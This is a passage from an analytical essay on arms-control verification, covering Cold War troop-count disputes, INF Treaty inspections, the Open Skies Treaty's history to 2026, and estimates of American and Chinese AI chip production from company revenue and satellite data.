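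Eastern armies also used soldiers for construction and other jobs that civilians often did in the West, so the two alliances could honestly disagree about who counted as a soldier.

Western estimates were uncertain too. In 1973, the CIA raised its figure for Polish forces from 235,000 to 279,600, mostly by more than doubling its estimate of air force personnel. Its estimate for Soviet forces in the area barely changed. The added Polish airmen did not count toward the ground troops in dispute, but a revision of 44,600 men for one country suggests that the CIA could have been wrong by tens of thousands elsewhere.

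NATO asked for figures broken down by unit, so that it could see where the two counts differed. The Pact released some figures but resisted giving the detail NATO wanted. Telling the Pact which division it had undercounted might also have revealed how NATO knew. SIPRI describes this as a general problem with exchanging data, and adds that governments that want to stall can conveniently use a quarrel over definitions as an excuse. It does not blame the failure in Vienna on the data alone. That seems right, because admitting to 950,000 men would still have left the Pact facing much larger cuts than NATO. The dispute over numbers let the Pact refuse those cuts without arguing against equality.

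In December 1985 the Western countries stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before the first cuts. They proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, followed by a three-year freeze with 30 inspections a year to check the remaining forces. The Soviet side objected that this was far too much inspection. NATO could drop its demand for believable figures only by asking for more access, and the Pact was not yet willing to provide either. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

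By then the Pact had become much more forthcoming. On 30 January 1989 it published detailed figures on both alliances for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. This was an answer to figures that NATO had published in November. The two counts of tanks appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* gives a third from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London:

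| Count | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| IISS, 1988–89 | 53,000 | 22,200 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 59,470 | 30,690 |

The Pact reported having about 8,000 more tanks than NATO said it had. The figures differed more for NATO, the more open alliance, whose tank count almost doubled between the first row and the last. Much of this difference probably came from counting rules, such as whether to include tanks in storage. Open societies produce plenty of figures about their forces, but the totals still depend on what is counted. Western sources also disagreed about which alliance had more troops. NATO put the Pact ahead by almost 900,000, while the IISS put NATO ahead by about 200,000.

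American officials called the Pact's figures "in the right ballpark," according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. New negotiations opened in Vienna that March, and the resulting November 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons instead of soldiers. It also gave inspectors the right to check the declared numbers on site.

### Stockholm and Gorbachev's openness

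In the mid-1980s, SIPRI thought the chances of any agreement on non-routine inspections were "virtually nil" for the foreseeable future. The forecast was reasonable given the record, but it proved wrong within a year or two.

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He wanted to spend less on the arms race, and he made openness, or *glasnost*, a policy at home. In the summer of 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. That August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, told a 35-nation conference in Stockholm that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection of military activities.

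The Stockholm Document followed in September. It required each country to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. A country that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, though it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. It had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, but had to stay away from sensitive sites. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

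The document applied to Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Soviet Union therefore opened the most heavily armed part of its own territory to inspection, while the United States opened only its forces in Europe. Moscow, which in 1957 had bargained over an inspection zone to the nearest thousand square kilometers, settled in 1986 for one that left out North America.

Gorbachev's politics are the simplest explanation, but Soviet secrecy had also lost much of its military value since 1955. American satellites had been photographing Soviet air bases for a quarter of a century, and the Soviet Union had missile submarines and thousands of warheads that could survive an attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts inspection more easily when it does little to improve an opponent's prospects in war. But these conditions had roughly held for years before Gorbachev, so they probably made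 the change possible without causing it.

### The INF Treaty

Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union, the more closed of the two countries, destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846.

Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations. The Soviet list included 650 SS-20s, a mobile missile with three warheads. Of these, 405 were deployed and 245 were not. Declaring non-deployed missiles was new, because SALT had left out spares.

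In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to compare what was there with the declarations. Other inspectors watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to closed bases to confirm that they were empty. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. An inspection team landed at an agreed airport and named the site it wanted to see. The host then had nine hours to take the team there.

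These teams could go only to sites that were on the list or had once been on it. Their inspections gave good evidence that the Soviet Union was not cheating at those sites, but the United States still needed satellites and spies to find a secret base elsewhere. A total ban made cheating easier to detect because a single SS-20 was enough to show a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles, analysts who saw one would have had to work out whether it was the 101st.

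In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure of the system used for this treaty and its successors. The system did have at least one embarrassing gap. In 1990, after a change of government, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a banned type of missile, which Moscow had secretly supplied. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Soviet officials said they had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and so did not have to list them. The number was small, but two years of inspections in the Soviet Union had not revealed the transfers.

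### Watching a factory exit

The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep making the SS-25, an ICBM whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. The same plant, at Votkinsk near the Urals, had assembled both missiles. Each missile left in a long canister, and an observer could not be sure from the outside which type it held. The United States therefore wanted portal monitoring, in which inspectors permanently watch a factory's exits and count what leaves.

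From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived in Votkinsk at any time. The INF Treaty required every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, or its longest stage, to leave through a single portal with a road and a railway line. Sensors registered each vehicle, and the inspectors measured any that might be big enough and let the smaller ones pass. They could look inside a large vehicle, and if it carried a missile canister, they could check the canister's size and weight against those of the SS-25. They could have a canister opened eight times a year. They could also patrol the fence to check for other exits.

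In 1990 the Americans added an X-ray machine that could examine part of a missile through its canister. Soviet officials wanted to settle the operating procedures first, and in March they shipped several missiles without X-raying them, despite American objections. The machine was meant to rule out banned missiles, but it did so by looking inside permitted ones that the Soviet Union still relied on for its defense. The dispute ended when the two sides agreed on procedures.

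The inspectors could not enter the factory buildings, and they did not know how many missiles were on the assembly line or what workers were putting into smaller trucks. They could count the SS-25s that left the plant after inspections began, but not those already in the field. They also could not detect assembly at another plant, so the value of the operation depended on American confidence that only Votkinsk could assemble such missiles.

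Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a missile the treaty banned. The numbers and rules were equal, but the Americans got a running count of new Soviet ICBMs. Magna had no complete missiles to count, so the Soviets learned mainly that the plant had not resumed making Pershing II motors.

In July 1991 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which kept this kind of monitoring for plants that made long-range missiles. It also provided for 16 types of inspection and a data exchange every six months, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that a later treaty, New START, dropped continuous monitoring at factories, and suggests that this was because the monitoring was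 expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

### The American retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

American governments had often demanded inspection when they expected the Soviets to refuse it. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I, wrote in a passage cited by SIPRI that Nixon told him to bring up on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept it. The demand was also popular at home. In one poll quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, 65 percent of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

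The Reagan administration took this approach further than its predecessors. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons that gave inspectors an "open invitation" to visit any military or government-controlled site on short notice. SIPRI saw no sign that anyone in Washington had analyzed, even superficially, how this would work. In early 1987 the United States asked for a similar right, known as "anywhere, anytime" inspection, in the INF talks.

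The Soviet position changed in 1987, when Soviet negotiators said they would accept very intrusive inspection as long as it also covered American bases abroad and private factories. In August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the chemical weapons talks in Geneva that his country would accept challenge inspections with no right to refuse. The same month, the United States withdrew its demand to inspect any suspected site under the INF Treaty. Officials correctly explained that a total ban on the missiles needed less inspection than a limit, but this was only part of the reason. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, admitted that the subject became harder the more they thought about applying inspection to the United States.

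On-site inspections could also expose secret weapons. Years earlier, a senator had suggested to William Colby, a former head of the CIA, that Americans might not want Communists running around their defense plants. Colby replied that Lockheed would not particularly like to see Soviet colonels walking through its "secret skunk works." That workshop had built the U-2 and, by 1987, the F-117, a stealth aircraft that the Air Force did not publicly acknowledge until November 1988.

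Private ownership also made openness unequal. Soviet factories belonged to the state, but most American weapons came from companies with competitors and commercial secrets. The Fourth Amendment protects private property against unreasonable searches, and American officials used this to explain why the 1984 draft covered only government facilities. They later extended the coverage to government contractors. SIPRI points out that these terms would have opened the whole Soviet chemical industry but left out most of the American one. The officials conceded that this favored the United States but called it unavoidable.

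The constitutional argument against foreign inspection was weaker than it sounded. SIPRI cites legal studies that found the Constitution allowed a good deal of it. The hard case was a "button factory," a plant with no apparent connection to weapons and too little evidence against it for a search warrant. No realistic treaty would have sent inspectors to many such plants. Congress would have had to pass laws to let inspectors into other private plants, which would have been politically difficult, but a determined government could have done it.

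Some American officials had doubted the approach before Gorbachev made it practical. In a CIA note of August 1985, one asked why anyone would want an arms deal so detailed that it needed on-site inspection when the other party was a huge, hostile country, "neurotic about secrecy." The question was fair, and the INF Treaty partly addressed it by banning whole classes of missiles, so that a limited number of visits was enough.

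Eisenhower's 1955 claim that the United States would lose nothing applied to aerial photographs, not to inspectors inside buildings. In the earlier example of 100 military sites, full inspection shows the Soviets only 10 new American ones. But those 10 stayed secret despite a free press and published budgets, presumably because somebody worked hard to hide them, and they may be worth more to a Soviet officer than the other 90. Moscow, by contrast, had to reveal even ordinary barracks for the first time, and these were often not worth much. An open society therefore has fewer secrets to lose from inspection, but its average secret may be more valuable.

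The open country also has more people who can object to inspections. A Soviet leader who wanted inspectors in a missile plant could order the director to let them in, whereas an American president had to consider the company, the courts and the Senate. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988. Wasil and colleagues describe how it trained inspectors to go to the Soviet Union and escorted Soviet inspectors around American facilities, partly to make sure they saw only what the treaty allowed.

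In the chemical weapons talks, the American demand lasted until July 1991, when the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in a proposal that let the host country restrict what inspectors saw. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 kept short-notice inspections of any site, public or private, but under rules for "managed access." A company may lock away papers, cover equipment and turn off computers before the inspectors enter. Its government must then make every reasonable effort to show them by other means that nothing hidden breaks the treaty.

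## The Open Skies Treaty, 1989–2026

### Bush revives the idea

On 12 May 1989, in his first major speech on relations with the Soviet Union, President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal and widened it to include all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. They would let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Bush said the flights, "complementing satellites," would give both sides a regular look at each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal*.

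Because it had satellites, the United States needed the photographs much less than it had in 1955. Boulden thinks Bush mainly wanted to regain the initiative from Gorbachev, who was making one concession after another while Washington only reacted. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the speech as tit-for-tat proposals meant to push the Kremlin toward a more open society. So the offer was again partly a test of Soviet intentions. Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, dismissed Bush's ideas as "offers from the past."

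Countries without satellites had more to gain. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, wrote in the New York Times that only large countries had satellites, but every party to an arms agreement in Europe would have to assure its own public that the others were complying. This inequality had hardly come up in 1955. A Canadian or Dutch government that wanted to see a Soviet tank base had to ask the Americans, who decided what to show it.

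That September, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to the idea in principle, with flight quotas based on each country's size. On 6 January 1990 Canada made a trial flight over Hungary. Hungary was supposed to fly over Canada in return but could not right away, and there was some talk of the Soviet Union flying in its place.

### Ottawa, Budapest and the agreement of 1992

NATO had published its plan in December 1989, and the Warsaw Pact answered it when the negotiations opened in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. Boulden describes both positions. The last column gives the terms of the treaty they eventually signed:

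| Question | NATO | Warsaw Pact or Soviet Union | Treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Each country uses its own | A common fleet, and only Soviet-supplied aircraft over Soviet territory | The observer's, unless the host chooses to supply one |
| Images | Allies decide among themselves how to share them | A common processing center, open to all parties | Any party can order copies |
| Flights | Quotas | Considerably fewer | Up to 42 a year over the largest parties |
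| Sensors | A few prohibited types, such as equipment for intercepting signals | Fewer types allowed | Four types, with limits on performance |
| Area | The whole territory of each party | Foreign military bases as well | The whole territory of each party, including foreign bases there |

The Soviet position would have reduced the West's technical advantage, because everyone would have used the same cameras and received the same pictures. Moscow's demand that flights over Soviet territory use Soviet aircraft also resembled its 1958 proposal, in which each country would have photographed itself. Eduard Shevardnadze had sounded much more willing in March 1989, when he said the Soviet Union would examine and adopt any control measure if it was reciprocal. But he was talking about an agreement on forces in Europe, and Open Skies would also cover Siberia and the Soviet Far East.

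In Ottawa the other Warsaw Pact members seemed ready to compromise, but the Soviet Union did not. The second round began in Budapest on 23 April, and the negotiators hoped to finish by the anniversary of Bush's speech. They soon gave up on that date and went home on 11 May without setting another.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and a coup by Soviet hardliners failed in August. The talks resumed in Vienna that autumn, and the Soviet Union broke up in December. On 24 March 1992, James Baker, the American secretary of state, and ministers from 23 other countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki. Russia accepted flights over its whole territory. The Western countries accepted the host's right to supply the aircraft, limits on the sensors and a system for sharing images, so the final terms drew substantially on the Soviet position of 1990.

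The flights had also become less threatening. In *Open Skies*, a book from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Dunay and Spitzer argue that satellites made aerial inspection less necessary and on-site inspection made it less useful. The Russians and Americans could agree on Open Skies partly because neither depended on it any longer. Satellites and on-site inspection presumably made the flights easier for Moscow to accept, because American inspectors were already living outside a Soviet missile plant and would not have learned much more from a photograph of its roof.

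### What the rules made equal

The basic rule of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), available from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, is that two countries have the right to make the same number of flights over each other. Each country also has a quota of flights it must accept every year and cannot make more flights than that in total, so a small country cannot watch everyone else while staying mostly unobserved.

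The quotas account for differences in size. A treaty annex published by the Government of Canada assigned 42 flights a year to the United States and 42 to Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party. Germany, Britain and France had 12 each, and Portugal had two. The annex also limits the length of a flight to 6,500 kilometers from Vorkuta in the Russian Arctic, 4,900 from Washington and 1,200 from either of the German airfields. The cameras can cover up to 50 kilometers on each side of the aircraft, so a single flight could photograph at most about 4 percent of Russia or a third of Germany.

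The quotas also dealt with the difference between one country and an alliance. Without a limit, Russia might have had to accept flights from all 16 members of NATO. The treaty capped the total, whoever was flying, and no single country could take more than half of another's quota. For the first period after the treaty entered into force, the negotiators divided up the flights in advance:

| Country | Flights over Russia and Belarus | Flights by Russia and Belarus |
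|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| Britain, France and Germany | 9 | 9 |
| Canada, Italy, Norway and Turkey | 8 | 8 |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (as one party) and Denmark | 2 | 4 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

The United States could fly over Russia twice as often as Russia could fly over the United States, but the totals for Russia and NATO were almost equal. Russia could have requested more flights over the United States but chose to use much of its quota in Europe. No other country asked to fly over the United States.

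The 1992 treaty lets the observing party choose its route and opens every point on the host's territory to observation. The host can propose a different route or altitude if a flight would be dangerous, but not to keep a place out of view, and it cannot refuse on grounds of national security. This rule addressed the old inequality between open and closed societies more directly than any other. The equal zones of the 1950s had let both sides bargain over which secrets to include.

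The sensor limits addressed the inequality in technology. An aircraft may carry ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and a type of radar that produces images through cloud. The cameras can be no sharper than 30 centimeters, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck, though two objects closer together than that blur into one. The infrared limit is 50 centimeters and the radar limit is three meters. Every sensor must be a kind that all the parties can buy, which kept the United States from using secret equipment that Hungary or Russia could not get. The treaty also bans equipment for intercepting radio and radar signals.

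The host's right to supply the aircraft became known as the "taxi option." It protects a host that suspects a foreign airplane of carrying hidden equipment, but it could also let the host provide a bad camera. The treaty therefore requires the host's aircraft to carry every permitted type of sensor at the maximum permitted performance, except that the radar can be somewhat worse. The observers may inspect the sensors beforehand and ride along, with one representative at each sensor station. If the host's equipment breaks down and cuts the flight short, the observing country decides whether the flight counts against its quota.

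When the observing country brings its own aircraft, the host has the same right to put people on board. It can send two monitors, an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor station. This could burden countries with small airplanes. According to an article-by-article analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Hungary asked for an exception, and light aircraft on flights of up to 1,500 kilometers need to carry only the two monitors and the interpreter. A country without a suitable airplane can borrow one from another party.

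The rules on images helped countries without satellites most. The observing country keeps the original and the host gets a copy, and any other party can order a copy from the observing country. The Moscow Times (2020) lists this as a right of all signatories. Portugal could therefore look at pictures of Russian bases without owning an airplane or using any of its flights. The system also preserved part of the Warsaw Pact's plan for shared data without creating a shared center.

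### One flight, from notice to photographs

Suppose the United States wants to fly its own aircraft over western Russia from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow. It has to notify Russia at least 72 hours before its team arrives. The notice gives the airfield, the names of the crew and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge it. The United States also has to notify every other party to the treaty.

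The aircraft flies to Russia with covers over its cameras that nobody can remove from inside. When it lands, the Russians check the covers and then inspect the aircraft and its sensors. The Americans submit their route after they reach Kubinka. If they submit it at noon, Russia has until four o'clock to accept it or propose changes. Russia can object because of bad weather, an unusable airfield or a violation of the treaty's flight rules. If the two sides have not agreed by eight o'clock that evening, the Americans can cancel the flight without having it count against their quota.

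The flight can start 24 hours after the Americans submit the route, which is noon on Friday in this example, and must end by nine the following Monday. The aircraft must fly directly from one declared point to the next and cannot circle over a site of interest. A storm, a mechanical problem or a medical emergency may force it to change course. Air traffic controllers may also divert it, but only for reasons outside the host's control. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, the negotiators wrote this condition to stop a host from using its controllers to send an aircraft away from something the host wanted to hide.

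The crew cannot transmit pictures from the air. After the flight, both sides watch as the film goes into sealed containers. If Russia develops the film, it must finish within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the exit airfield. If the United States does, it has ten days from the aircraft's departure from Russia. Each side can send two officials to watch the other develop film. When an aircraft carries two identical cameras and produces two negatives, the country that did not supply the aircraft picks the one it wants, so the supplier has no reason to make one worse.

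Within a week of leaving Russia, the Americans must send all parties a report of where the aircraft went and when its sensors were on. Other governments can then order copies of the pictures they want.

This timetable gives the host at least three days to prepare for a flight and about one day to prepare for a particular route. A day is enough time to push a prototype into a hangar, but not to easily hide a tank regiment. The Pentagon planned to use the time to warn American facilities when a flight might photograph them, through an automated system described in an overview from the Federation of American Scientists (1996). The overview describes concerns about military equipment that stood outdoors during testing, and about plant layouts, power sources, ventilation and cooling ponds, from which a skilled analyst might learn something about a company's secrets. The warning period thus protected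 the kind of secret that open societies tend to have, though it was just as useful to a Russian commander who wanted to hide something.

### Flights and disputes, 2002–2019

The treaty could not enter into force until every party with a quota of eight or more flights had ratified it, and Russia and Belarus did not do so until 2001. It took effect on 1 January 2002, nearly ten years after the signing. Countries held practice flights in the meantime, and the United States took part in dozens. The first official flights were in August 2002, and an American crew made its first one over Russia that December.

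The parties made 67 flights in the first year and 74 in 2004, and had made more than 1,500 by 2020. The United States continued to fly over Russia far more often than Russia flew over the United States. In 2005 the United States received only two requests for flights over its territory, both from Russia and Belarus. The exchange between Russia and Britain was more even. By one British count, Britain had made 26 quota flights over Russia, and Russia had made 20 over Britain.

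The most serious disputes were about small areas. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers, saying that a long Polish flight there had disrupted civilian air traffic. The treaty's annex allows flights of up to 5,000 kilometers from Kubinka, and it sets separate limits for some outlying places, such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, but not for Kaliningrad. The American government called the new limit a violation, which is the better reading of the text.

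The limit probably hindered the observers less than one would expect from the legal argument. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometers, so an aircraft that photographs 50 kilometers on each side could in theory cover all of it in a 500-kilometer flight. But pictures near the edges of the photographed strip are less useful, and a crew that found a base under cloud might not have had enough distance left to try again.

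The dispute over Georgia began with a rule that observation aircraft must stay at least ten kilometers from the border of a country that is not a party to the treaty, so that their cameras do not photograph much of it. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent countries. Neither was a party, so Russia closed a strip of its own territory along their borders to observation flights. Georgia and almost every other government considered both regions part of Georgia, which was a party, and said the rule did not apply. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012, and a later dispute between the two countries prevented regular flights by any party in 2018.

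A compromise was unlikely, because accepting flights in the strip would have meant conceding that the regions belonged to Georgia. The commission of member states that oversees the treaty in Vienna could not settle the dispute either, because it decides by consensus and a single objection can block a decision.

Other refusals were closer to what the treaty was meant to prevent. In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise in central Russia. Russia had complaints too, including that in February 2016 Turkey had refused a flight near the Syrian border and over NATO air bases.

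In 2018 the United States responded to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad by shortening the flights it allowed over Hawaii and ending overnight stops for Russian crews at two air bases. These measures put some pressure on Russia while keeping all US territory open to observation. But Russia kept its limit, and the measures made the treaty slightly less useful to Russia without making it more useful to the United States.

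### Who gained more from the flights

Eisenhower had expected the United States to lose nothing from mutual photography, but by 2016 senior American officers were saying that the flights helped Russia more. That year Russia asked to use digital cameras over the United States. The treaty had specified black-and-white film, which was becoming hard to buy. Some people argued that digital cameras would let Russia collect more precise intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the pictures would help Russia study American bases, ports and other infrastructure.

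Their argument depended on what each country could see without the treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 100 important sites and that one flight photographs 20 of them at random. The United States has recent satellite pictures of 95 Russian sites, while Russia has recent pictures of only 70 American ones. On average, a flight gives the United States one new picture and Russia six. The United States is still the more open society in this example, but because its satellites are better, it gains less from the flights than Russia does, the reverse of 1955.

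The critics had a reasonable point, since Russia had fewer good satellites than the United States, but they often treated the flights as Russia's only way to get similar pictures. By then, American companies also sold commercial satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. If Russia could buy recent pictures of another 20 sites, the flight in the example would provide only two new ones. The new cameras would not have been a big improvement either, because the 30-centimeter limit applied to digital images as well as film. They did make the pictures easier to process and compare, which was probably the more serious part of the complaint.

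The critics also considered only two countries. In the same example, an ally with no satellites would get 20 new pictures from its own flight, could order more from other countries' flights, and could publish them. American satellite images are usually secret, and a government that shows one may be accused of inventing it. Russia would have had trouble calling pictures from a treaty flight over its territory fake, because Russian monitors were on board and their government received a copy. An ally's own flight also gave it some choice over where to look, which it would not get from satellite images shared by the United States.

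American officials sometimes used the flights to show support for an ally. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine. They could have learned what they needed from satellites, but the flight let Ukrainians see that an American military airplane had come.

The answer depends on whether one counts the United States alone or includes its allies. The flights had become a modest source of intelligence for the United States, and they exposed it to some Russian observation. Its allies would have found the flights harder to replace, and the United States and its allies together probably still gained more than Russia did. An American president who cared mainly about what the United States itself gained could still reasonably decide that the treaty was no longer worth the trouble.

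### The two withdrawals

President Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed the restrictions near Georgia among the violations. He said Russia also appeared to be using the pictures to plan attacks on American and European infrastructure with precise conventional weapons. Soviet officials had made much the same complaint about Eisenhower's flights in 1956. The United States gave formal notice on 22 May 2020, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

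France, Germany and other European governments regretted the decision, although they shared the complaints about Russia. Ukraine had opposed it, fearing that Russia would restrict flights further or ban them, leaving Ukrainians with less information about Russian troop movements. Washington offered to share some of its intelligence to make up for the loss. This might have given the allies better pictures than before, but it would also have returned them to the position Clark had complained about in 1989.

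When the United States left the treaty, it created a new inequality. The European parties and Canada could still photograph Russian territory, but Russia could no longer photograph the United States. It could still fly over American bases in Europe, if the host countries continued to allow this. Russia also suspected that the allies would pass their pictures to Washington, so it asked them to guarantee they would not. It did not get a guarantee it considered sufficient, and on 15 January 2021 it announced that it would leave too.

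Russia's withdrawal took almost a year. In May the Biden administration said that the United States would not rejoin, President Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia's membership ended that December. Russia had good reason to object to the sharing of images, since the treaty had given it flights over the United States in exchange for American flights over Russia. But Russia had spent years restricting flights over some of the places that other countries most wanted to see, which left the treaty with fewer defenders in Washington.

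The treaty remains in force in 2026, and its 32 parties still fly over one another. All but Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine belong to NATO. In the original distribution, 54 of 89 flights were to or from Russia and Belarus, so without Russia the treaty has lost most of its purpose. The remaining parties can keep their crews trained and their aircraft certified in case Russia returns, but flights between allies, such as a German flight over Spain, do not relieve much suspicion.

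Commercial satellites have filled part of the gap. In late 2021 and early 2022, as the last treaty rights over Russia expired, companies published pictures of Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. But buying pictures does not give a government the independence that Clark wanted. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government program.

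## What can be seen of American and Chinese AI chip production, 2022–2026

Commercial satellites can photograph an AI data center but not the chips inside it. Outsiders therefore estimate the number of chips mainly from company accounts, and American companies publish far more useful ones than Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker. According to the research institute Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the main chip designers sold chips in 2025 with as much computing power, on paper, as more than 10 million Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Huawei accounted for about 530,000 of these H100-equivalents.

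"American production" is a loose term. American companies design the chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, firms such as Dell and Supermicro build many of them into servers, and buyers may install them outside the United States. Nvidia's accounts can show roughly how many chips it sold, but not how many are in the United States. Chip accounting would also need shipping and customs records.

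### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The company reports its data center revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. It reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. To convert this into a number of chips, an analyst has to subtract the revenue from other products and divide the rest by a price per chip.

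Networking, the cables and switches that connect the chips, is the largest item to subtract. It made up $14.8 billion of $75.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to April 2026, or 20 percent, according to ANI's *NVIDIA reports record USD 81.6 billion first quarter revenue*. In the quarter to October 2025 it was 16 percent, going by the figures in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Nvidia was already replacing these categories when it gave the April figures, and the new ones divide revenue by type of customer, which is less helpful for counting chips. Epoch AI assumes that another 1 to 5 percent of the revenue from computing products comes from software and cloud services. A reasonable guess is therefore that 20 to 25 percent of the revenue comes from things other than chips.

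Prices are less certain. Epoch AI's figures imply $38,000 to $49,000 for each Blackwell Ultra, the chip that made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025. A newer system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The Rubin price in this table is only a guess, based on the new chip costing more than the old one:

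| Quarter to October 2026 | Revenue | Left for chips | Assumed price per chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | $20 billion | $15–16 billion | $50,000–90,000 | 170,000–320,000 |
| All other data center sales | $87.6 billion | $66–70 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 1.34–1.84 million |
| Total | $107.6 billion | $81–86 billion | | 1.5–2.2 million |

Nvidia probably sold between 1.5 and 2.2 million AI chips in three months. The guess about Rubin has little effect on the total, because most of the revenue still came from older chips. The second row treats all the older chips as Blackwell Ultras, so the true number would be higher if Nvidia also sold many cheaper models.

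The older prices were probably still usable in October, because Nvidia was absorbing higher costs and filling orders at the agreed prices. But it plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which begins around February 2027. If it charged 15 percent more, an analyst still using the old prices would count 15 percent too many chips.

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave figures that can be used to test this method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the generation of the H100) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, and each Blackwell contains two, so he meant 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells from revenue. Its Hopper estimate was about 8 percent too high and its Blackwell estimate about 15 percent too low, but its total was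 within about 2 percent of Huang's. It may have assigned some of the revenue to the wrong generation.

This result is good but not fully independent, because Epoch AI used Huang's figures when it chose its Hopper prices. Huang's figures were also suspiciously round. A treaty inspector would care about the difference between generations, because a Blackwell does much more computing than a Hopper.

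### Google, Amazon and what American companies leave out

Google does not publish how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has. Much of the evidence comes from its supplier Broadcom, which handles the chips' physical design and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom sold about $20 billion of AI semiconductors in 2025. It said custom AI chips made up about 65 percent of its AI semiconductor sales in one quarter, which would mean about $13 billion for the year if that share held throughout. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google.

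The number of TPUs that money bought depends on the type. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a v6e and $12,000 for a v7, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips. Google was buying both in 2025, along with a third type. Neither company publishes the mix, so Epoch AI had to rely on product announcements and conversations with experts. It revised its assumptions in January 2026 after more expert feedback.

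The main evidence for Amazon's chip count came from its data centers. Epoch AI used satellite data and company statements to estimate that two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi had about a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It guessed how many Amazon had elsewhere and published a total of 2.5 million in early January 2026. On 5 February, Amazon said that just over 1.4 million had "landed." Epoch AI corrected its estimate in March, according to its *Changelog*.

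The original estimate was almost 80 percent too high, even though Amazon is a publicly traded American company whose largest sites anyone can photograph from space. The satellite pictures gave a useful minimum but could not show what was in Amazon's other buildings. Even Amazon's own number is a little ambiguous, because "landed" could mean that the chips were running or only that they had been delivered.

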